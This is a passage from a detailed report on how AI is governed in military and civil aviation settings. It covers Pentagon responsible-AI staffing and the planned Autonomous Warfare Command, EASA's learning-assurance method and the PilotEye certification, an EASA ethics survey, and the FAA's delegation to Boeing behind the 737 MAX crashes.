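In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force across the department and set new timelines for development. He told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with it. The strategy also redefined responsible AI to include using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This clause concerns limits set by suppliers such as Anthropic, whereas the 2020 principles were limits that the department placed on itself. A ministry could reject suppliers' limits while strengthening its own checks, but the vacancies in the division suggest that the Pentagon has not strengthened its checks.

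Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech at SpaceX that month, saying that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years were unacceptable and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The GAO takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that filling the division's posts would help the CDAO reach its goal of speeding up AI. It cites the Pentagon's 2022 plan, which states that responsible AI overcomes hesitancy because soldiers adopt tools they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

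Neither side has measured the effect, but the facts give Hegseth's claim little support here. The Responsible AI Division cannot refuse a project, and the working council did not meet for most of a year, so neither can have held up much. On the other hand, the lack of staff has not visibly hurt adoption. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports the department's claim that AI use rose nearly nineteenfold, though under half of the department had adopted it. Much of that growth is probably office staff using chatbots, so it is weak evidence of whether soldiers trust a program that marks targets.

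Whether a check costs time or saves it depends on numbers that the Pentagon could collect. Suppose a check adds *c* weeks to every project and finds a serious fault in a share *p* of them, and that each fault would take *r* more weeks to repair after fielding than before. The check then saves time on average if

p × r > c

Suppose a check takes two weeks, one project in ten has a fault, and missing that fault adds thirty weeks of repair. The check then avoids an average of three weeks of repair per project, so it saves time overall. If only one project in twenty has such a fault, the average falls to a week and a half, and the check slows the department down. It might still be worth doing, since this calculation leaves out anyone the faulty system harms in the meantime. Supervision may therefore speed adoption with some checks and slow it with others, which makes speed a risky basis for the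 whole case. Supervisors who justify their work by speed alone have no argument for waiting when that is the right advice.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

If the planned Autonomous Warfare Command goes ahead, supervisors will soon have to deal with a powerful new organisation. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Hegseth promised it a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and wants decisions and money to move closer to frontline units. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. They also promised not to "replace one bureaucracy with another".

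Judging systems by performance is a real check, and harder to fake than a form, but it is better at showing whether a drone works than what else the drone hits. A unit that reports forty destroyed vehicles will look successful, and unless somebody examines the footage, nobody will learn that six of them were farm trucks. The command would therefore need people whose job is to count errors, but because the letter promises little bureaucracy, those jobs would be obvious ones to leave out.

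West and Strasiser's memo of 30 November calls for guidance on robotics career fields by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year, and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. None of the milestones that Vincent describes concerns testing or supervision. The memo is only one page long, so this is weak evidence of the team's intentions.

Congress's role will affect the rules the command must follow. The president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander, according to the National Law Review. The budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need a new law. A Senate draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, so the same organisation could buy a system and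 evaluate it. In December, support for the command in the bill looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers that he already has, West and Strasiser wrote. This would be quicker than passing a law, but he would choose the conditions himself. A law could tie the new powers to testing and reporting duties that a later secretary could not cancel with a memo. Some senators already seem inclined to ask for more such duties. Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, all Democrats, wrote on 21 September that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

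### Promoting and supervising at once

The CDAO is responsible for spreading AI through the department and has the main responsibility for policy oversight of it. In spring 2026 the department also gave it oversight of the Maven Smart System, and plans to extend the system to more users, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The wider Maven project detects objects in images and video so that commands can find them quickly. The CDAO is now responsible for Maven's success, although it should also be the first office to report the system's weaknesses.

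There are decent arguments for combining the two jobs. People who build a system know where it is likely to fail, and good AI engineers are scarce enough that a ministry may not be able to staff two offices. A separate supervisor also tends to arrive late and to see only what the builders choose to show. But combining the jobs causes problems when they compete for the same people. CDAO officials' explanation for the working council's long gap leaves unclear whether that happened there, because the toolkit and guidance that took up their time were partly about managing risk. The gap looks more like a very small staff failing to keep up than promotion crowding out supervision. Still, the office's leaders could leave the posts empty without approval from anyone outside the office.

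France has more openly combined developing military AI with overseeing it. In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then minister of the armed forces, announced a ministerial agency for defence AI to develop the technology for the forces and make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the ministry adopted a policy on military AI and gave the agency oversight of it. The agency will therefore have to judge whether the forces' AI follows the policy, including tools it developed or encouraged others to buy. The defence ethics committee only advises on general questions, so it can't correct the agency's judgement of a particular project.

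India created two defence AI bodies in 2019, after a task force led by the chairman of the conglomerate Tata Sons reported in 2018. The Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs and the service chiefs attend, gives strategic direction and policy guidance. The Defence AI Project Agency carries out the work and has a project budget of about one billion rupees a year. The results the ministry publicises are mostly products, including 75 that the minister presented together in July 2022.

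The Indian council can stop a project, as the American working council cannot, because its chairman runs the ministry. But a minister who has presented 75 products to the press is unlikely to be the first to look for faults in them, and a council at that level could not examine 75 systems. Supervision needs staff below the council with criteria to apply. In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then chief of the defence staff, launched a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, covering reliability, security, transparency, fairness and privacy. The framework gives evaluators criteria, but its effect will depend on whether they work for the project they are evaluating.

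A ministry that cannot afford two offices could still separate the reporting lines. The head of the Responsible AI Division could report to the deputy secretary or the Pentagon's testing director while still working beside the CDAO's engineers. Congress made a similar change in the defence law for fiscal year 2024, which ordered the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces, to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider the same for the CDAO's head. That would restore the office's rank, but the same person would still both promote AI and supervise it.

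### Templates from NATO and the UN

NATO defence ministers agreed in October 2022 to create the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has no large AI programme of its own to promote. Its national experts first met in February 2023. Their main task was to write a certification standard that companies and public bodies could use to check AI projects against NATO's six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. NATO wanted the standard by the end of 2023.

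A common standard would help with the Air Force's complaint about secretive suppliers, because a manufacturer can refuse to show its data to one customer more easily than to thirty. A ministry with three people working on responsible AI could also use tests that others had paid for. However, NATO certification has much less force than certification in aviation, because NATO has no inspectors who can ground a member's drone and each ally decides for itself whether an uncertified system may go into service.

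In 2024, Yasmin Afina wrote draft guidelines for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) to help governments that are just starting to develop a national strategy on AI in security and defence. The guidelines present a published strategy as both a tool of government and a way to build confidence between states, since neighbours can read what a country intends to do. These guidelines are not binding, and a state can publish a good strategy and then not follow it.

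A detailed published plan makes neglect easier to detect. The GAO could report that 29 tasks were incomplete because the Pentagon had listed 64 tasks in 2022 and named the offices responsible. Auditors could do much less with five principles, because a principle such as "traceable" has no clear point of completion. A government that follows UNIDIR's template would do well to list tasks and responsible offices as the American plan does, and to add a date to each task.

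## Aviation regulators and the certification of AI

Civil aviation authorities can bar a system from flight until its maker shows that it meets the rules, a power that the responsible AI offices in defence ministries lack. But the rules were designed for software that people wrote line by line. In October 2025 AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

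### How an authority oversees an aircraft

Oversight starts with published requirements, such as limits on how often a failure of a given severity may happen. A manufacturer applies for a type certificate for a new aircraft design. The authority's engineers agree with the company on how it will prove that the design complies, read its analyses and watch some of the tests, then issue or refuse the certificate. However, the authority delegates many of the checks to the company's own staff. A firm can apply for a supplemental type certificate to modify an existing design, for example by adding a warning system to a light aircraft.

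Organisations need certificates too. An airline, factory or repair shop must show that it has competent staff and sound procedures, and inspectors return to check. Once an aircraft is in service, its operators and manufacturer must report serious defects. The authority can then issue an airworthiness directive, which orders a repair or restriction by a certain date. In the worst case, it can ground every aircraft of that type, as authorities around the world did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

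The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Cologne certifies the designs of most aircraft, engines and equipment in the EU. National authorities, which EASA audits, license pilots and most airlines and inspect individual aircraft. EASA also drafts the rules, and the European Commission turns the binding ones into law. EASA issues detailed specifications and "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one way of meeting a rule, though companies may propose another.

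EASA would certify the design of an AI cockpit warning system, and a national authority would look at how an airline trains its pilots to use it. National inspectors will also encounter AI office tools, such as a program that plans maintenance. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) proposes a test for whether such tools need formal qualification. A tool may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies the output, but does need it if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check. The test is sensible, but a planner who has checked two hundred correct schedules in a row will probably check the next one less closely.

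### Why the software rules do not fit a neural network

Airborne software normally follows the standard known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into smaller requirements and write code for each. They must trace the links in both directions, so that every requirement has code and a test, and no code exists without a requirement. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

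A neural network passes these checks too easily. Its code consists mostly of a few routines that multiply and add, which engineers can easily trace to requirements. Processing a single photograph runs nearly all of them, so one test image could achieve almost complete code coverage without showing how well the network handles gliders. The network's behaviour comes from its trained numbers, and no requirement explains why they have the values they do.

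Testing every input is impossible. A one-megapixel black-and-white image with 256 shades has 256^1,000,000 possible forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Engineers can still write a requirement for the whole function, such as detecting every light aircraft within three kilometres in clear daylight, and test against that. But they lose the chain of smaller requirements that would help a reviewer see why a test failed and what else might fail for the same reason.

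In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, a German Aerospace Center study, Werner (2025) calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for AI. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, regulators must now assess training data and validation methods as well as the software.

### Levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems partly by how much of the work a person still does. Its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 set out four levels, and its latest concept paper splits three of them into sub-levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains the sub-levels and applies them to an imaginary system that looks for other aircraft.

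| Level | Who decides | What the system might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | AI output has no link to a decision | Sort camera images in the background |
| 1A: augmentation | The pilot | Mark another aircraft on the display |
| 1B: help with decisions | The pilot | Suggest a turn to the left |
| 2A: cooperation | The AI acts to help the pilot reach the pilot's goal, and the pilot can override it | Make the turn |
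| 2B: collaboration | The AI and the pilot share a goal, and the pilot remains mainly responsible | Work out with the pilot how to pass two aircraft at once |
| 3A: supervised advanced automation | The AI, with a person who can step in when alerted | Avoid traffic while somebody on the ground watches for alerts |
| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | The AI | Avoid traffic with nobody watching |

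A system with a low level of automation can still pose a high risk. A warning system that fails to detect an airliner, for example, could do more harm than a fully automatic system that moves empty aircraft around an apron. EASA therefore also gives each system an assurance level based on how much damage a failure could cause, and asks for more evidence when the potential damage is greater.

### A traffic detector from data to certificate

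To certify the system at level 1A under EASA's method, a company first describes who will use the detector, for what and in which conditions. The conditions for the whole system are its operational domain. The operational design domain describes the conditions for the AI part alone in more detail, for example daylight, visibility above five kilometres, and other aircraft that fill at least twelve pixels of the image.

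EASA treats these two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer cannot trace an output to a particular rule, but can check whether the detector was working within the limits for which the company has evidence. This approach is weak because it relies on a person or system to detect when the aircraft leaves those limits. A pilot can see that night has fallen, but may not realise that a distant aircraft fills only nine pixels of the image.

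The company then assesses the safety, security and ethical risks. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA wants this analysis in full for every application, but the depth of the later work depends on the level and the possible damage.

The work on the network itself is called learning assurance. Because the network learns its behaviour from data, the company has to show that the data are correct, complete and representative of the design domain. If the company divides the domain into four kinds of light, five backgrounds, six types of aircraft and five distances, there are 600 combinations, and 60,000 test images provide an average of 100 for each. If the network finds the aircraft in all 100 images of one combination, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the network misses fewer than about 3% of aircraft in that combination. Some combinations, such as gliders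 at dusk, will have far fewer images because they are hard to collect.

The company must also show that the network works on images that were not used to train it. Results on single images can make a detector look more reliable than it is, because misses in successive frames are not independent. If they were, a detector that misses an aircraft in one frame out of ten would miss it in ten frames in a row only once in ten billion times. But a white glider against a bright cloud looks much the same in the next frame, so a network that misses it once may well miss it ten times. The company therefore needs tests on whole encounters as well as single images, and whole encounters are much more expensive to film.

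Engineers usually draw the development of an airborne system as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and the trained model, and the second covers the version that runs on the aircraft. The second matters because engineers often round a neural network's numbers so that it fits on a small onboard computer, and the rounded network may miss a faint aircraft that the original barely detected.

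EASA wants evidence on pilot alerts, training and override, and warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. For example, a detector whose camera takes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. With one false alarm per 10,000 images, the pilot gets between three and four an hour. If a real conflict occurs once in fifty hours, the pilot sees about 180 false warnings for each real one and will soon stop looking up. A detector can therefore be right on 99.99% of images and still be useless in a cockpit. A pilot may also trust the detector too much and stop looking out of the window, a problem that takes longer to appear and is harder to test.

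EASA also distinguishes the explanations pilots need from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. Pilots need a little information at the right moment, perhaps just a box around the other aircraft and a sign of how confident the system is. The others need a detailed technical record, so a company that saves only what the pilot saw will have little to give investigators after a collision.

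Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds only limited EASA guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into evidence about a network. For example, a company has to convert a pilot's "good visibility" into a range of contrast values in images and justify the conversion. If two companies convert it differently, EASA will have to compare evidence that does not measure quite the same thing.

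After certification, the company has to watch for declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. For example, if manufacturers start selling electric aircraft with a new shape, the detector may not recognise them as reliably, and the company needs to notice this before a pilot does.

### The first applicant

PilotEye, a detector from the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean, has been in this process for years. It uses a neural network to spot drones, gliders and other aircraft that may not carry a transponder. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, an article based on company material, Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, and EASA has been validating the work at the same time.

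The certificate has repeatedly missed its expected date. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that the companies first expected it by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By June 2025 they were aiming for the end of that year. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that delegations from the FAA and EASA had made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices and completed two of four audits. The audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review, in that order, so the regulators probably still had to examine most of the test evidence. The companies wanted certification at level C, the middle of the scale.

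It is unclear whether the regulators have issued the certificate since. No announcement seems to have followed, and in September 2026 EASA still described AI assistance for pilots as something industry was exploring. If EASA had certified the first such system by then, it would have had good reason to mention it. Vertical reported that Destinus, a European developer of civil and defence flight technology, had agreed to buy Daedalean and expected to complete the purchase by the end of 2025. Destinus may have other priorities.

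Five years is a long time for a system that only draws a pilot's attention to something, but the regulators have been developing their method during the same project. According to AOPA, Daedalean's chief executive said that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before it. EASA and Daedalean had also published two joint reports on assurance for neural networks, in 2020 and 2021, and the W-shaped process comes from that work. Regulators can hardly learn a new technology without the people who build it, but the first company to be assessed under the method also helped to develop it, which is a reason to want someone else to review the results.

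### Where the European rules stand

EASA's programme consists of a plan, two concept papers and two formal proposals, and none of them is yet a binding requirement for AI.

| Document | Date | What it covers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Plan and levels | EASA is carrying it out |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, and the basis for the proposals |
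| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses were still pending in September |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds level 3 and other AI techniques | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general specifications to each aviation domain | Still to come in September 2026 |

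NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it changes the rules. EASA presents it as its response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements reach aviation mostly through EASA's own rulemaking. The proposal contains detailed specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA will at first limit how critical an AI function may be and exclude systems that continue to learn in service. The exclusion is easy to defend, since a detector that retrained itself on each day's flights would no longer match the version that was certified.

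The general specifications will not be enough by themselves, because different parts of aviation, such as maintenance and air traffic control, work under different regulations. The second proposal is meant to add AI requirements to each set of regulations. Under EASA's terms of reference, the project covers the aviation domains that the AI Act requires and others, such as aerodromes. AVweb reported during EASA's AI conference in September 2026 that the second proposal had not yet appeared.

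The June concept paper goes further than both. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under the roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also explores level 3, where the responsible person may be somewhere else or not present at all. For that level, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA describes two substitutes for a watching pilot: a remote person whom the system alerts, and an independent monitoring system that imitates human oversight. The monitoring system is an odd substitute, because it needs certifying itself if it uses AI, and if it follows simple rules, it may not recognise the unusual situations the operator needs it for.

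The paper also allows for ready-made models, including large language models, under strict limits on how critical the function may be. EASA does not present any of this as definitive guidance. A company can use the paper to prepare, but cannot demand a certificate because it has followed it.

### The American and British approaches

The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is much shorter than EASA's concept papers and contains principles and planned work, not draft requirements. It usefully distinguishes learned AI, whose model stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA wants to work within the existing rules, begin with lower-risk uses, rely on standards that industry helps to write, and ask for less evidence for a private light aircraft than for an airliner. The roadmap also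 warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this obscures who is responsible. EASA's other name for its level 2B, human-AI teaming, fits poorly with that warning.

An American manufacturer still needs a certificate even though there are no special AI rules, and the FAA can set the conditions for a new technology project by project. This suits the first applicant, who gets terms that fit its product, but the second may not be able to read those terms. EASA's approach takes longer and produces hundreds of pages, but anyone can read them and object.

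Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) now certifies designs itself. The CAA's AI strategy covers both how it will regulate AI in aerospace and how it will use AI itself. The strategy follows five principles that the British government set for all regulators: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision and obtain redress. These principles have more ethical content than the FAA's, but the CAA does not seem to have published anything as detailed as EASA's draft specifications. British companies that need detailed guidance, for example on how much data to collect, will probably use EASA's papers.

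The UK was right to plan for its regulator's own use of AI. Xcert AI, a tool that helps engineers with certification and compliance work, was one of ten finalists for a prize at EASA's 2026 conference. Software may soon help write the evidence that regulators rely on to certify other software.

### Ethics inside the certificate

It is uncertain whether any state has a standing ethics council for AI in civil aviation comparable to the French defence ethics committee, since a national authority may have a little-known panel. The nearest European body is the EASA Scientific Committee, which dates from 2022 and has eleven international experts who advise EASA's executive director. Its work programme includes AI and automation, according to EASA (2024), but its remit is scientific. EASA advises Asian and Pacific authorities to set up a group with expertise in safety, operations, certification,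 data, cybersecurity, law and human factors, but does not list ethics.

EASA instead makes ethics part of the evidence for approval. Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation by EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, sets out what the developer of a system would have to ensure:

- neither the data nor the trained model creates or reinforces unfair bias
- a level 2 system does not create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate its user
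- a level 2 system and its intended use have no "socially unacceptable characteristics"

EASA's slides on the revision show that it kept an assessment of environmental impact but moved overreliance to the human factors part of the framework. That seems right, because a simulator can measure whether pilots trust a detector too much.

A traffic detector trained mostly on European and American aircraft may miss types that are common in Africa, which puts the people in those aircraft at greater risk. Certifiers can deal with this kind of unfairness by asking for detection rates by aircraft type and refusing the certificate until the gap closes. They cannot deal with social acceptability in the same way, because no test measures it, and the developer makes the first assessment of its own product.

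### The survey of professionals

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on an EASA survey of aviation professionals, which was open for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and had 231 valid respondents. They read eight hypothetical cases, ranging from AI that allocates airport terminals to AI that monitors a pilot's body, and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each from 1 to 7. Those who rated their acceptance 3 or lower then explained what would have to change.

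The average over all cases was 4.4. Berlenga calls this slightly positive, taking 3.5 as the middle of the scale, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so respondents were closer to neutral than the report suggests. Two scores were below the midpoint: comfort with a case about losing skills, in which AI replaces an air traffic controller (3.62), and trust that pilots' bodily data would remain private (3.86). Comfort was highest, at 5.17, for the allocation of terminals, which has no direct link to safety.

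EASA (2025) said in its press release that about two-thirds of respondents had rejected at least one case, which would be about 154 of the 231. The main text of the survey report gives 171, or 74%. Berlenga does not explain the difference, but the higher figure is safer to use because it comes with a count. Neither figure shows general hostility to AI, since both include anyone who accepted seven cases and rejected one.

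The respondents do not represent the profession as a whole. EASA found them through its own AI community and digital channels, 81% were men, and three-quarters worked directly with AI. A random sample of pilots might well have been more sceptical or less informed. Some respondents also skipped questions, and only 182 of the 231 rated their acceptance of bodily monitoring.

According to Waller, in the six cases where the survey asked about regulation, between 80.5% and 98.3% of respondents wanted rules, and between 51.8% and 76.5% wanted EASA to do the oversight. When asked who should be accountable for a system that works alongside a person, 39% chose the organisation that deploys it and only 6% chose its user.

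The 2,395 remarks from people who objected are perhaps the most useful result. About 30% concerned the AI system itself, 28% its effects on people and 11% the use of data. Only 6% were categorised as concerning threats to aviation safety. Some of the rest bear on safety indirectly, but many are about jobs, privacy and the feeling of being watched, which a safety regulator does not usually handle.

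### What a separate council would add

EASA includes ethics in certification, so a developer that fails its ethics assessment could be denied approval. Defence ethics committees have never had that power, and a developer can ignore the British ethics panel without consequence. Certifiers also see the test results and can ask for more. A council outside the process would probably receive a summary and give an opinion on it, but have no say over the certificate.

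The arrangement works least well when people object to a system's purpose. In the survey's case on bodily monitoring, respondents read that their airline has chosen to fly with a single pilot and an AI system on the ground, then say whether they would accept sensors that measure their workload. They are not asked whether there should be only one pilot. Certification also leaves this kind of question out, because the applicant chooses the system's use. EASA's phrase about socially unacceptable characteristics could allow a certifier to consider whether the use itself is acceptable, but an engineer has no criteria for deciding that and no mandate to speak for passengers.

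Some ethical choices also look technical. The June concept paper includes an idea called net safety benefit, under which a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. A traffic detector that prevents ten collisions and contributes to one might therefore need less evidence than it would if only its failures were considered. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA would set a minimum level, exclude the most catastrophic failures, and leave the decision to its own governance board. The idea is reasonable, since people would also die without the detector. But the person killed in the collision it contributes to may not be among those it would have saved, and trading one group's risk against another's is an ethical judgement that people outside the agency might want to see.

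Respondents to the survey disagreed about who should make such judgements. One wanted an "independent security council" to oversee both EASA and the FAA. Another thought that EASA should never even propose rules on ethics, because in a democracy that is the job of elected assemblies. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), lists three urgent challenges for politicians or regulators, starting with professionals' rights over their data.

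There is also a case against a council. Airworthiness files contain trade secrets, so members would have to read them in confidence and might then be unable to explain their opinions. A second body could delay systems that save lives, and companies could play one body off against the other. A council might also give certifiers an excuse to stop thinking about ethics themselves.

A council that gave opinions on classes of use rather than individual products would avoid most of these problems. It could publish opinions on single-pilot flight, bodily monitoring or net safety benefit before anyone had applied for a certificate. Germany did something similar for cars with a temporary commission on automated driving, which published twenty ethical rules in 2017. EASA could add a philosopher, a working pilot and a passenger representative to its Scientific Committee. That would cost little, but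 the members would still advise the executive director, so EASA would need to publish their opinions and its replies.

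## Separating regulators, operators and accident investigators

Certifiers see more than an ethics council would, but most of their evidence comes from the company they are certifying, and in the United States the company's own employees may also do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on this arrangement for the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. The FAA could have refused the design, but the people who knew most about its weak point worked for Boeing and reported their doubts to Boeing. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod patrol aircraft. The ministry that bought and flew the aircraft was also responsible for its safety.

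### The two MAX crashes

The MAX is a version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, without a command from the pilots. MCAS did not use machine learning. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one, so a single bad reading could set it off.

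On 29 October 2018, a bad reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, on the same aircraft, a third pilot riding in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. That flight's captain reported some of the warnings but not the fix, so the next crew did not know about it. On 10 March 2019, another bad reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

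The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it for the committee's majority, which is a reason to be cautious about its judgements, but many of its facts come from Boeing's emails and reviews by other bodies.

### How MCAS got through

Engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and failures with worse ratings need more protection, such as a second sensor. For MCAS the rating depended on how fast pilots would react, which federal guidance assumes takes about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing kept the four-second assumption and did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification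 that would have brought more FAA scrutiny. Four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the simulator result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

Minutes from 2013 record Boeing employees worrying that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a Boeing employee representing the FAA approved the plan. Boeing denies hiding anything, and told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new.

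The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments and went to groups that did not talk to each other. The panel thought that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

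In the worst example, in March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### Delegation to Boeing

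Since 2009 the FAA has delegated most of this work through its Organization Designation Authorization programme. A company sets up a unit of its own employees, who examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf and decide whether they meet the rules. The company still pays and supervises them. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep anything new or safety-critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

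The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 Boeing delegates, or more than 60 delegates per engineer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Boeing's internal procedures also restricted delegates' direct contact with the FAA.

The FAA's delegates at Boeing did spot the problem with MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which occurred in the two 737 MAX crashes. They raised these questions inside Boeing, which did not deal with them properly, and the FAA never heard them. More expertise would not have helped much, because Boeing already had it. The delegates needed a way to reach the FAA without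 going through their managers.

FAA managers also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this regulatory capture. Two cases do not prove it, since managers may have good reasons to overrule an engineer. But in a 2020 draft survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety.

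### The case for delegation

It is hard to see how the FAA could do without delegation. *View from the Wing*, a travel blog that favours delegation, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more (*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, 2026). An engineer who has worked on one flight control system for ten years will also know things about it that a visiting inspector will not. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If the FAA took all of this back, it would have to hire on a huge scale or make companies wait years. Other countries delegate too, and the FAA has done so for over 50 years.

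American airlines also had an excellent safety record, with a single passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than ten million flights a year. The committee's staff reply that this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Most of the decisions behind it were routine ones on well-understood designs, so it is weak evidence on whether companies should check their own new designs.

According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the international panel took a middle position, concluding that with adequate FAA engagement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". That seems right, and it means that which tasks a regulator delegates matters more than how many. A regulator could safely delegate 95% of the work if the 5% it kept included every system that can move the controls by itself.

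AI makes this separation harder. Under EASA's approach to neural networks, much of the evidence concerns training data that the manufacturer collected, and outsiders will struggle to judge whether those data are complete. Regulators will therefore be tempted to delegate more of the assessment of these systems, though they ought to do it themselves.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. An earlier House bill described its own purpose as reforming certification and making sure that the FAA and manufacturers have strong safety cultures (U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-579*). The Act as passed is more concrete:

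- Under the U.S. Code, the FAA approves each new member of a delegated unit at a company that designs aircraft, engines or propellers, starting with those selected from January 2022. A company may appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days, but only if it has a safety management system.
- A company's supervisors may not interfere with the work of its delegates.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.
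- For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the assessment.
- The FAA may receive up to $10 million a year to train its certification staff. Congress later extended this to 2028.

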